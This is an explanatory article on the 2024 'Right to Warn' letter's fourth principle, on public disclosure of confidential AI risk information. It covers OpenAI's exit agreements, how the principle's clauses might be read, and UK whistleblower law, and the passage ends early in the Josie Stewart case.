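# Public release of confidential AI risk information as a last resort: the fourth right-to-warn principle

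## The 2024 letter and the agreements that prompted it

A "right to warn" is a proposed protection for people who work at AI companies and want to tell outsiders about dangers they have seen on the job. The phrase comes from *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published on 4 June 2024. The signatories asked companies building advanced AI to commit to four principles. Under the fourth, a company would promise not to retaliate against people who publicly release confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

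Employers normally treat public release of confidential risk information as a breach of contract. The 2024 letter's request that companies allow it as a last resort grew out of a dispute over the agreements OpenAI asked departing employees to sign.

### Some terms

People who join a technology company usually sign a confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, in which they promise not to share non-public information they learn at work. This information includes internal discussions and test results as well as trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An unpublished method for training a model could well qualify. A tester's email complaining about having had too little time is confidential, but it would be odd to call it a trade secret.

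A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise, and it can cover opinions and facts that are already public. Someone under a confidentiality agreement alone may still call a former employer reckless, provided they reveal nothing they learned inside, but a non-disparagement agreement prohibits that too.

The line is less clear in practice. In May 2024 simeon_c, a user of the online forum LessWrong, started a discussion about OpenAI's agreements. One participant, who had signed about three of the company's NDAs, defended them as standard and reasonable but called non-disparagement terms "way more problematic". Another replied that people who have signed a broad NDA rarely work out its limits and end up sharing almost nothing about the organisation. Both could be right, because people may say less than their contracts permit.

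Retaliation is harm done to someone for speaking up, such as dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or the loss of equity. A protected disclosure is one for which the law forbids retaliation. Whether a disclosure is protected depends on what the person reveals and who hears it. The person may tell the employer, through an internal channel that can run up to the board; a regulator or other public authority, which lawyers call an external channel; or the public, directly or through the press. Some legal systems use a tiered scheme in which disclosures to the employer are the easiest to protect, disclosures to a regulator must meet more requirements, and disclosures to the public must meet the most. The fourth principle concerns the public tier, though the signatories addressed it to companies, not legislators.

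### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. By his account, which The New York Times published on the day of the letter, he told Sam Altman, the chief executive, in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety". Altman claimed to agree, but not much changed. Kokotajlo quit in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's standard departure papers.

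The contents of those papers became widely known on 17 May, when Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported on them. In a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced, Piper described a lifelong ban on criticising OpenAI. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. A departing employee who declined to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), which for many was worth millions of dollars.

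Companies often offer extra severance pay in return for a signature. Departing OpenAI employees who didn't sign stood to lose pay for work they had already done. In a discussion that simeon_c began, one participant at first assumed that the equity at stake must be unvested, which people lose anyway when they quit, but later added a correction calling OpenAI's terms "unusually brutal".

The secrecy clause also helps explain why outsiders had heard so little. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, dates the practice of threatening equity to about 2017. Anyone who signed gave up the right to mention having signed. The terms became public only after a person who had refused to sign, at a high financial cost, disclosed them.

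Kokotajlo told the New York Times that the equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, while AIWI put the sum at risk at nearly $2 million. On LessWrong he estimated it at about 85% of his family's net worth, counting the equity itself. If it was worth $1.7 million, losing it would have left the family with about $300,000. He said he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say, and in the end he kept the equity too.

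OpenAI backed down within a week. On 18 May Altman replied on X, in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes at length. Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, adding "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling vested equity, but said he had not known about it. Four days later Vox published leaked company documents. Gizmodo reported that they included the equity terms and that Altman and other senior executives had signed them. His signature makes his claim of ignorance harder to accept, though he may not have read every clause.

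On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also promised to drop the non-disparagement language from its exit papers and to release former staff from existing clauses, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg therefore described the release as covering a majority of past employees. The Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, later wrote that OpenAI had released all of them, overlooking this exception.

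Outsiders could not easily check who was free of the agreement. People still under it could not say so, so a LessWrong post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, invited those who were free to declare it publicly. Continued silence would then be some evidence that a person was still bound. AIWI reports that more than 500 people may have signed the agreements and that five have publicly confirmed their release. This is weak evidence that the rest are still bound, since a person may be free to speak but not want to.

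OpenAI gave up its restrictions on criticism but kept the confidentiality terms that employees accept when they are hired. Kokotajlo had pointed out in the LessWrong discussion that those terms still bound him. He could now call OpenAI irresponsible without risking his equity, but he could not safely publish an internal document to show why. Nothing prevented another company from writing the same exit terms, or OpenAI from bringing them back. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, observe that OpenAI's promise did not change the law.

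### The letter and its signatories

After the Vox report, Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, approached Kokotajlo and later represented the group without charge. Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, a former OpenAI engineer, organised the letter.

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name. Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Ziegler had left OpenAI, Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked there. The other six, four current OpenAI employees and two former ones, signed anonymously. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter but were not signatories.

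Nanda was the only person to sign by name while employed at either company. Kokotajlo said current OpenAI employees did not sign by name because they feared retaliation. Ziegler told the Associated Press that he had not been afraid to speak up internally between 2018 and 2021, but that he worried about the commercial pressure that had built up since.

Press accounts of the list vary, and some are wrong. TIME's *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers From the Public* has the numbers right. The New York Times wrote of a group including nine current and former OpenAI employees, where the letter has eleven. OnLabor, a blog on labour law, repeated the nine and described the letter as an attack on OpenAI for "recklessly racing" towards human-level AI. Those words come from Kokotajlo's newspaper interview; the text of the letter criticises no company by name. Verdict gave eleven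 as the total. VentureBeat had the right total but left Wainwright out of its list of names. A Washington Post story, which Stars and Stripes (2024) carried, placed current and former Anthropic employees among the signers, and TechRepublic did much the same. The only link to Anthropic, a rival AI company, was that Nanda had once worked there. (Saunders and Ziegler have joined it since, which may add to the confusion.)

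In short form, the signatories asked each company to commit to:

1. No agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and no financial reprisals for such criticism.
2. A verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. A culture of open criticism, in which staff may voice concerns publicly so long as they protect trade secrets.
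4. No retaliation against people who publicly share confidential risk-related information after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had conceded much of the first principle by the time the letter appeared. The fourth principle covers the confidentiality terms that OpenAI left in place when it backed down in May.

### Why the signatories thought ordinary protections fall short

The case for the principles rests on two premises. The first is that AI companies know a good deal that outsiders do not about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. The signatories wrote that companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. An executive order of October 2023, for example, required AI companies to disclose development and safety-testing plans to the US Department of Commerce,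 but gave the public no access to them.

Saunders later described a problem that only an insider would have known about. In September 2024 he told a US Senate subcommittee that, for long periods at OpenAI, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) contrasts this with OpenAI's public claims to take security seriously. The testimony is one former employee's account.

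Another episode shows how hard such accounts are to check. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI, and that some OpenAI staff believed the product contained an unreleased GPT-4. A Microsoft spokesperson denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. The records that might settle the dispute belong to the two companies.

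The signatories' other premise was that existing whistleblower laws mainly help people who report lawbreaking, while no regulation yet covered many of the dangers they had in mind. This was a broadly accurate description of American law in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that general anti-retaliation laws in various states may protect a whistleblower if the reported conduct breaks some other state law. Bullock and Arnold make the same point about California's general whistleblower statute, which they consider the most important existing protection for staff at the leading AI companies.

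Bullock and Arnold illustrate the gap with an invented company. Its internal tests show that a new model, with some coaxing, will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, misdescribes the test results in public and releases the model. Bullock and Arnold think a resourceful prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but that before one it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law. An employee who was fired for reporting the tests in confidence to a government agency might therefore have no remedy. The employee's position would be even weaker if the company had kept quiet about its results, because the public misstatement is what a prosecutor would most likely use.

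Legislators have since narrowed the gap in places, notably in California in 2025. Moreover, the premise shows only that people who report lawful dangers need some form of protection, and an employee could have that protection for reports to a regulator without having any for disclosures to the press. The signatories answered that no government yet had effective oversight of these companies, which left employees among the few people able to hold them to account in public.

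### How the companies answered

OpenAI replied the same day. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its record on safety, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep talking to governments and civil society. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that OpenAI also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and safety leaders from the company. The hotline had existed only since April and the committee only since late May.

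The statement neither accepted nor rejected the fourth principle. A hotline partly provides the anonymous process described in the second principle, but it is internal. The signatories had complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Ziegler told CNN that it was hard to judge from outside how seriously OpenAI took its safety commitments.

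Google DeepMind made no public comment, and TIME and Axios reported that it had not responded to them. Juliette Powell, who studies employee protests at New York University, told TechRepublic that big technology companies were very unlikely to agree to such terms and enforce them.

A letter of 1 July 2024, written for "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, the letter urged the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from taking concerns to regulators. Those rules protect communication with regulators and would not have helped an employee who wanted to go to a newspaper. Five senators wrote to Altman about the agreements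 the same month. It is not publicly known whether the agency acted on the complaint.

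## What the fourth principle asks for, clause by clause

The fourth principle has four sentences. The first contains the promise not to retaliate, and the rest set out how much people who go public should reveal and what they should try first. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, calls all four of the letter's requests "principles, not laws", and expects that anyone implementing them would have to work out more details. He adds that employees and the public should still be able to tell whether a company is broadly respecting them, but the wording does not always make that possible.

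### Who makes the promise and who benefits

Only the company makes the promise, and it covers only current and former employees, not the contractors, outside testers and unpaid academics who may see the same test results. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) criticise bills before the US Congress for a similar gap. They point out that outsiders do a large share of the serious testing, and that a company can suspend the account of a tester who finds something inconvenient.

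The promise also covers only people who "publicly share" information. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, reports that the company dismissed the three for allegedly passing information to an outside AI safety organisation, which is not the public. Read literally, the fourth principle would protect an employee who gave a document to a newspaper but not one who gave it to a few experts, which the signatories can hardly have wanted. The second and third principles let employees take concerns to an independent organisation, among others, but neither explicitly promises not to retaliate.

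### What an employee may reveal

The information has to be "risk-related". Saunders defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause harm in future. He sets no minimum for how bad or how likely the harm must be, so a biased hiring tool and a model that could help someone build a weapon both count. Personal grievances don't count. One of his examples of misuse is an employee who uses an invitation to post about safety work to complain about her manager.

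Within confidential information, Saunders marks off intellectual property and trade secrets, by which he means information about how internal AI and software systems work that another organisation could use to copy them. This is narrower than the usual legal meaning, which can also include a list of customers. He then sorts information by principle:

| Principle | Information | Who may hear it |
|---|---|---|
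| 1 | Public facts, and opinions that reveal nothing confidential | Anyone |
| 2 | Confidential information related to a concern | The board, regulators and an independent organisation |
| 3 | The same, without trade secrets and other intellectual property | The public as well |
| 4 | All confidential information related to a concern | The public, once other processes have failed or if no adequate one exists |

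The third principle already goes further than most employers would like. Saunders imagines a company whose staff openly tell each other they care little whether their AI systems make fair decisions. An employee who repeated this outside the company would breach an ordinary confidentiality agreement without revealing anything about how the technology works. Saunders thinks the company should allow this.

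The fourth principle's duty to try other processes first covers confidential information in general. But if the third principle lets employees tell the public about internal conversations and test results immediately, that duty matters only for trade secrets. On that reading, someone with an embarrassing but nontechnical email could release it today under the third principle, even though the fourth would require them to try other processes first.

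The fourth principle could be read as a rule about trade secrets. That reading fits Saunders's table but not the example that another signatory, Jacob Hilton, used to explain the letter, because his example involves no trade secret. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces Hilton's explanation. Hilton's example is the Preparedness Framework, the document in which OpenAI sets out how it will test for dangerous capabilities. The company might give the staff who carry out those tests too little time. An employee who saw the company break its commitment would, Hilton wrote, have nobody to tell except the company.

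The alternative reading limits the third principle to opinions and general descriptions, and applies the fourth to all confidential material. The letter's wording slightly favours this reading, since the third principle concerns people who "raise" concerns and the fourth concerns people who "share" confidential information. Companies would also find it easier to accept, because they would get a chance to respond before any internal material came out.

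On either reading, the signatories accepted that people should not release confidential information "unnecessarily". They did not say whether someone who releases too much would lose all protection or only protection for the surplus material. Mowshowitz thinks any sensible version of the principle would put a heavy risk on employees who turn out to be wrong, or who share anything that was not fully necessary. That risk would deter most careful people, who cannot know in advance how much evidence outsiders will need. A gentler test would be whether the employee reasonably believed the material was necessary. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that US law already uses a reasonable-belief test for government employees who report serious dangers.

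### The process that has to come first

The signatories use "adequate process" to mean the anonymous process requested in their second principle, which must reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. OpenAI's internal hotline would not have qualified in June 2024.

If an adequate process exists, employees must use it first and may go public only after it fails. If none exists, they "retain their freedom" to go to the public. TIME summarised the principle as protecting a whistleblower who goes public after trying and failing to raise concerns through the proper channels. This summary leaves out the case where there are no proper channels. That case was the more important one in 2024, because the signatories evidently believed that no company had yet built an adequate process.

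In the process Saunders describes as adequate, an employee's report goes at the same time to every board member, to someone at a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission (if the concern falls within its remit), and to a technical specialist at a government body that has expertise but no regulatory power. A phone line to one board member who can identify the caller would be inadequate, because that member could suppress embarrassing reports.

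He also hopes that the independent organisation would have enough standing to announce, without giving details, that it had received several confidential concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on some issue. This would warn the public while protecting the company's secrets. If such an organisation existed and people trusted it, employees would rarely need the fourth principle.

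A company that accepted the principle could therefore limit its own risk by building an adequate process. Its employees could go straight to the press until it did so, but would then have to wait. Mowshowitz thinks this is the purpose of the clause, because companies, or at least OpenAI, would probably not create a process that people really used unless failing to do so had consequences.

### Where the wording runs out

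Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, called the request "underdefined" and thought it would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they saw fit. Mowshowitz thinks this is overstated, though he also thinks the principle goes too far. The text does set real conditions, but the signatories did not settle who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. If employees decide this for themselves, Achiam's description is nearly right.

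Leaving the decision to the company would be no better. Saunders expects companies to design their processes, and set the limits of confidentiality, to keep everything quiet. He wants them not to retaliate against anyone who criticises the process, or who takes a concern to the public claiming that the process has failed. In practice, then, the employee is the first to judge whether it has failed. It is unclear whether she keeps her protection if she turns out to be wrong. The independent organisation would be a natural choice to judge such claims, but the signatories did not give it that role.

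A deadline removes some of the difficulty, because anyone can check whether it has passed. In Saunders's example of good conduct, an employee called Eve reports a concern through an anonymous process at a company called AICorp. Company policy gives AICorp 30 days to explain how it will deal with the concern. When no reply comes in that time, Eve talks to a reporter, sharing as little confidential information as she can. EU law relies on statutory deadlines in much the same way. In his example of bad conduct, Eve ignores the process and posts a Twitter rant that includes intellectual property. Saunders does not discuss a case where she does only one of these two things wrong, such as waiting out the 30 days and then publishing the company's code.

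It is also unclear whether Eve may go public if AICorp replies on day 29 that it has investigated and disagrees. If a process fails whenever the danger remains, she may do so after any answer she finds unconvincing. If it fails only when it denies her a fair hearing, a polite and reasoned refusal rules out going public, and the company could refuse every report that way. Saunders leans towards the fair-hearing view, writing that employees should never need the public option if other processes are "fair and responsive". The independent organisation can help settle whether the process has failed. If its experts have read the report and side with the company, Eve has had her hearing. If they side with Eve and the company carries on regardless, it is hard to deny that the process has failed.

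A process can also harm the person who uses it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, has said that the company's human resources department gave him a formal warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. When OpenAI later dismissed him, officially for a leak, he says it told him that the memo was why he was fired rather than warned again. Mowshowitz gives only Aschenbrenner's side, but if it is accurate, few colleagues would have wanted to raise concerns the same way. This risk is presumably why the signatories insisted on anonymity.

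The fourth principle contains no exception for urgent danger. Suppose a company with an adequate process for raising concerns plans to release a model in a week, and Eve discovers today that its safeguards do not work. She must "initially" raise the concern internally, but the deadline for a reply is three weeks after the release. One could argue that a process too slow to prevent the harm has already failed. That reading goes beyond the literal wording, though most of the signatories would probably have agreed with it if asked.

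In the closing sentence, employees keep their freedom to "report their concerns" to the public where no adequate process exists, but the signatories did not mention confidential information there. A company's lawyer could argue that the change of wording was deliberate. Employees can only "retain" a freedom they already have, and no employee under a confidentiality agreement is free to hand out internal documents. On this view, Eve could tell the public that she was worried but could not show why.

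The broader reading is more convincing. The whole principle concerns confidential information, and Saunders places all confidential information related to a concern under it. The narrow reading would also, strangely, let employees at companies with no adequate process reveal less than employees at companies that had built one. Even so, the limit on unnecessary release applies to "any effort" to report concerns. Eve could use a document where her account needed it, but the principle doesn't give her general permission to publish files.

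### What the company gives up

The signatories did not define retaliation either. Hilton mentioned dismissal and lawsuits for damages, and recalled that OpenAI's sign-on agreements had once put vested equity at risk if the company dismissed someone for "cause", which included a breach of confidentiality. Sayidali and colleagues describe a subtler form of pressure, which is exclusion from share sales. Employees of a private company usually cannot sell their shares on an open market and depend on sales that the company organises, so an employee shut out of those sales would keep her equity but usually have no way to sell it.

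Smaller penalties are even harder to rule out, because no pledge could list them all. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI testing organisation METR, wrote that laboratories can be less keen to work with a critic, enforce confidentiality more strictly against her, or make life difficult for her colleagues.

Mowshowitz treats dismissal, loss of equity and lawsuits as separate forms of retaliation. He thinks it is highly reasonable to ask that companies, at a minimum, not sue or blacklist people who sound the alarm, but he doubts that any promise not to retaliate is credible. Dismissal is probably the hardest to police, because an employer can usually give another reason for it. Lawsuits and cancelled shareholdings leave a record, so it would be easier to hold a company to a promise to avoid them.

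### Who could enforce a pledge

A company can give up its own right to sue over a breached agreement, but it can't waive the rights of a business partner whose information the employee also revealed, and it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. Employees who disclose trade secrets can face criminal charges in the United States, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, so an employee could keep her job and equity and still be prosecuted.

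An employee who wanted to enforce the pledge would probably rely on contract law. The California Supreme Court's decision in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) suggests how much protection that would give her. In 1986 Pacific Bell, a telephone company, told its managers that it would retrain and reassign them if their jobs disappeared, as long as no change materially affected its business plan. It ended the policy in 1992, and 60 former managers sued. Both sides agreed that such a policy can become a contract, which employees accept by continuing to work. The court held 4–3 that the company could end the policy even though the stated condition had not occurred. To do so, an employer must have kept the policy in force for a reasonable time, give reasonable notice and not interfere with vested benefits.

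California courts would probably treat an AI company's pledge similarly. Staff who stayed on after the announcement could argue that the pledge had become part of their contract. People who had already left would have a weaker case because they gave nothing in return. The company could withdraw the pledge for the future, but it could hardly withdraw it just after a disclosure and then dismiss the person responsible. It might also word the announcement carefully enough to avoid creating a contract.

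The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might also take an interest. In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The law firm briefing *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2023) notes that the announcement contained no enforcement terms, but that a company that broke its public commitments could face action from the commission. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* goes further, arguing that the commission can enforce the commitments. A promise to employees is a less obvious target than a promise about product safety, because it is not clear that customers rely on it. Even if the commission won a case, that might do little for the employee who had lost her job.

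### The Eve case

A fuller version of Saunders's example shows what the principle would mean for one person. Eve works at an AI company that has published a safety report on its new model. On day 0 she reports internally that the company left a dangerous test result out of the report. The omission broke no law. By day 30 she has had no reply, and she considers going public. She holds three pieces of information:

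- (a) the bare finding, that the model produced a dangerous result and the company left it out
- (b) the internal scores from the test
- (c) the test method, which is a trade secret and would help attackers

If the company has no adequate process, the fourth principle allowed Eve to go public on day 0. If it has one with a 30-day deadline and she used it, the company's silence counts as a failure of that process, and she can go public now. She would have to wait longer only if an adequate process existed and she had gone to her manager instead of using it.

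She may then reveal (a), since without it there is no warning. She may reveal (b) if people would not otherwise believe her, and she could reasonably withhold the scores until the company denied the finding. Publishing the method in (c) would be unnecessary, because the public can understand that the company hid a dangerous result without learning how to reproduce it. Only the limit on unnecessary release rules out (c), since the principle can extend to trade secrets and the signatories wrote no separate exception for information that is dangerous in itself.

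## Public disclosure under UK law

A company can decline to adopt the fourth principle, but the law in Great Britain already gives workers a limited right of the same kind. Under strict conditions, a worker who takes confidential information to a newspaper can win compensation from an employer who punishes her for it.

Parliament created this right in the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) traces the Act to scandals and disasters of the 1980s and 1990s, in which staff often knew that something was seriously wrong but were afraid to speak up. The rules are in Part IVA of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, which sets up a tiered scheme. A worker has to show that her information is of a kind the scheme covers and that she met the conditions that apply to the person or body she told. Northern Ireland has separate but similar legislation.

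### Danger counts without illegality

Section 43B covers information that the worker reasonably believes tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, a danger to anyone's health or safety, damage to the environment, or deliberate concealment of any of these. The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the list. The worker must also reasonably believe that disclosing the information is in the public interest.

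In the UK, a disclosure about a danger to health or safety can qualify for protection even if no law has been broken, so the signatories' main complaint about American law doesn't apply. An employee of Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical company wouldn't need to name a law that it had broken. The danger can also arise anywhere, so an employee in London could report on a model trained in California.

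The test is whether someone's health or safety has already been "endangered" or is "likely" to be. People can be in danger without coming to harm. A factory owner who takes the guard off a saw endangers the workers even if most of them are never injured. On that reading, an employee needs to believe that a model will probably expose people to a serious risk, but not that it will probably hurt them. A company's lawyer could object that a 3% chance of disaster is by definition unlikely. The employee's argument is easier to make about a model that is a week from release than about one the company might build in five years.

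Saunders's idea of a risk-related concern covers more than British law does. A concern about a biased hiring tool would probably qualify for protection in Britain only if the tool broke discrimination law or some other legal duty. Part IVA also protects only disclosures of "information". An employee who merely calls her company reckless may not have disclosed any, so British law gives less protection to simple criticism, which the letter's first principle covers.

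British law covers more people than the letter does. Section 43K extends protection to agency staff, some contractors and some trainees, and to people who used to work for the company. An unpaid academic who tests a model from outside probably has no protection under either.

A disclosure never qualifies for protection if the worker commits an offence by making it. This matters most for people who handle official secrets, who could include AI company staff with access to classified test results. The fourth principle has a similar gap, because a company's promise can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. UK law also doesn't protect lawyers who reveal privileged information that a client gave them while seeking advice.

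### Telling the employer or a regulator

Under section 43C, a worker who reports to her employer needs only the reasonable beliefs already described to be protected. If the employer has authorised a procedure for reporting to someone outside, a report to that person counts as a report to the employer. So if an AI company set up the anonymous process in the letter's second principle, with an independent expert organisation among the recipients, its staff could report to that organisation under the same conditions as reporting to the company.

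Under section 43F a worker may also go to a "prescribed person", meaning a body or official the government has listed for a particular subject. She doesn't have to tell her employer first. She must reasonably believe that the matter falls within that person's remit and that what she discloses is substantially true.

The list of prescribed persons has no obvious entry for a dangerous AI model. Under the *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014*, the Health and Safety Executive and local authorities receive reports about risks to the public from work activities. Regulations from 1998 divide workplaces between them, and offices usually fall to the local authority. The proper recipient for a warning about a model that could help someone build a weapon might therefore be a London borough's environmental health team. The government's guide to the list, *Whistleblowing*, directs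 people to other regulators for some related concerns: Ofcom for online services regulated under the Online Safety Act 2023, the Information Commissioner for data protection, and the Competition and Markets Authority for services that harm consumers.

A worker can also tell any member of the House of Commons about any matter on the list. MPs have no testing laboratory, but they can question ministers, and the Bill of Rights 1689 protects what they say in Parliament. A warning could reach the public this way even if the employee had met only the conditions for telling a regulator. This may be the most useful route British law offers, though the signatories didn't mention it.

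The AI Security Institute, a government research organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, is the body best placed to understand such a warning, but it had no entry of its own in the order as of April 2026. The government added new prescribed persons on 2 June 2026, but the update notice in *Whistleblowing* (2014) does not identify them. Unless the Institute is among them, or her employer has authorised reports to it, an employee who takes a concern there has to meet the same conditions as one who goes to the BBC. A tribunal would surely view her choice more favourably, but that gives her little reassurance when she is deciding whether to report.

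The Secretary of State can prescribe a body by order, so adding the Institute wouldn't require a new Act of Parliament. The list already includes the NSPCC, a children's charity, so a body doesn't have to be a regulator to qualify. The government has used recent orders for other priorities, such as adding the Treasury in 2025 to receive reports about breaches of financial sanctions. The campaign group ControlAI proposes a larger change, an independent AI regulator, because the companies' safety commitments remain voluntary. Such a regulator would be a natural addition to the list.

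### Going to the press

Section 43G covers disclosure to anyone else, including journalists and the public at large. The worker must reasonably believe that the information, and any allegation in it, is substantially true. She must not disclose it for personal gain, which would rule out selling the story. (The signatories set no such condition.) Going public must be reasonable in all the circumstances. She must also pass through one of three gateways:

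- **Fear of retaliation.** She reasonably believes that her employer will subject her to a detriment if she tells the employer or a prescribed person.
- **Fear for the evidence.** No prescribed person covers the matter, and she reasonably believes that someone is likely to conceal or destroy evidence if she tells her employer.
- **An earlier report.** She has already told her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing.

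The earlier-report gateway resembles the fourth principle's requirement that other processes have failed, but it is much easier to meet. The worker only has to have made the report, and doesn't have to wait for a deadline or show that anyone ignored her. She can use the gateway even after a prompt and reasoned refusal, a case the fourth principle leaves in doubt. A tribunal considers the quality of the company's answer when deciding whether she acted reasonably.

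A worker who fears retaliation can skip the internal report. The signatories made no such exception for companies with an adequate process, presumably because they expected anonymity to remove the fear. The evidence gateway is less useful than it looks because it applies only where no prescribed person covers the matter, and the Health and Safety Executive and local authorities together cover most dangers to the public that arise from work.

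The anonymity that the signatories insisted on would protect an employee from retaliation at first but weaken her legal claim later under British law. If she used an anonymous hotline and then went to the press, she would have to prove that the earlier report was hers. If the company punished her before she went public, she would also have to show that it had known or guessed who made the report.

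To decide whether a disclosure was reasonable, a tribunal must consider who received it, how serious the matter is, and whether the problem is continuing or likely to recur. If the worker had already reported the problem to the employer or a regulator, the tribunal must also consider what the recipient did, or could reasonably have been expected to do, in response. If that report went to the employer, the tribunal considers whether the worker followed any procedure the employer had authorised. This gives companies a reason to have a procedure, much as the fourth principle does, but a worker who ignored the procedure might still win.

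The remaining factor the tribunal must consider is whether the disclosure breached a duty of confidentiality that the employer owed to someone else. A preliminary ruling by the Employment Tribunal (2023) describes this as a duty owed to the employer, which is not the statutory wording. If an AI company's employee publishes a customer's data or a business partner's designs, that counts specifically against her. If she publishes only the company's own secrets, the factor doesn't apply, though the tribunal can still take the breach into account among all the circumstances.

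Section 43G has no exact equivalent of the signatories' warning against releasing confidential information unnecessarily. A tribunal would reach much the same result through the section's general test of reasonableness, which a worker who publishes a whole archive to prove one point will find hard to meet.

### Exceptionally serious dangers

Under section 43H, a worker can go public without meeting any gateway condition if the matter is "of an exceptionally serious nature". She must still reasonably believe that what she discloses is true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably overall. In judging reasonableness, the only factor the tribunal has to consider is who received the information.

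This provides an exception for urgent danger, which the fourth principle lacks. An employee who discovered a week before release that a model's safeguards didn't work could call a journalist the same day if the danger was serious enough.

She would be taking a considerable risk. Parliament did not define "exceptionally serious", and the government's guidance, *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons*, leaves the question to tribunals case by case. The wording is also stricter than in the other conditions. A worker who is wrong about the facts keeps her protection if her belief was reasonable, but the matter must actually be exceptionally serious, and a reasonable belief that it was may not be enough. Experts disagree widely about how dangerous advanced AI is, so an employee who believes a model could kill thousands of people might face a tribunal that hears equally qualified witnesses who disagree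 with her. If there is time, she would be wise to report internally first, even if only a few hours earlier, because that also opens the earlier-report gateway.

### Contracts and compensation

Section 43J voids any term in an agreement between a worker and her employer so far as it would stop her from making a protected disclosure. OpenAI's 2024 exit papers therefore could not have legally prevented a British employee from disclosing a matter that met the conditions above. The terms could still bind her on other matters, subject to the courts' separate public-interest defence to claims for breach of confidence. The worker has to predict whether a tribunal will consider her disclosure protected before she knows which parts of her contract she can ignore.

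Staff in a London office often work for a British subsidiary but receive shares from the American parent company. Section 43J applies to agreements with the employer, so the parent could argue that the section does not cover its share plan.

Section 47B of the same Act gives a worker the right not to suffer "any detriment" from her employer because she made a protected disclosure. This is broad enough to include the smaller penalties, such as worse assignments, that the signatories left undefined. Under section 103A, dismissing an employee is automatically unfair if the disclosure was the main reason. Compensation for such a dismissal has no upper limit. Within seven days of losing her job, an employee can also ask the tribunal to order that her pay continue until the hearing.

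A worker's motive has little effect on whether the law protects her. Parliament removed the requirement of good faith in 2013, so an employee with a grudge can still win her case. According to MyLawyer's *What qualifies as disclosure?*, however, a tribunal can cut her award by up to 25% if she acted in bad faith. MyLawyer also warns that a worker who only threatens to disclose something has no protection. An employee who wants to give her company a final chance would therefore be legally safer repeating her concern than saying she will call a reporter on Friday.

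### The Stewart case

Josie Stewart, a civil servant, volunteered for about two weeks in the Foreign Office's Afghan crisis centre after Kabul fell to the Taliban in August 2021. Another official, Raphael Marshall, later told a parliamentary committee that the evacuation had been chaotic, and ministers publicly disputed his account. On 7 December Stewart gave BBC Newsnight an anonymous interview to support Marshall. The following month she sent the same journalist two emails marked as officially sensitive. The journalist tweeted images of them, accidentally revealing Stewart as the source.

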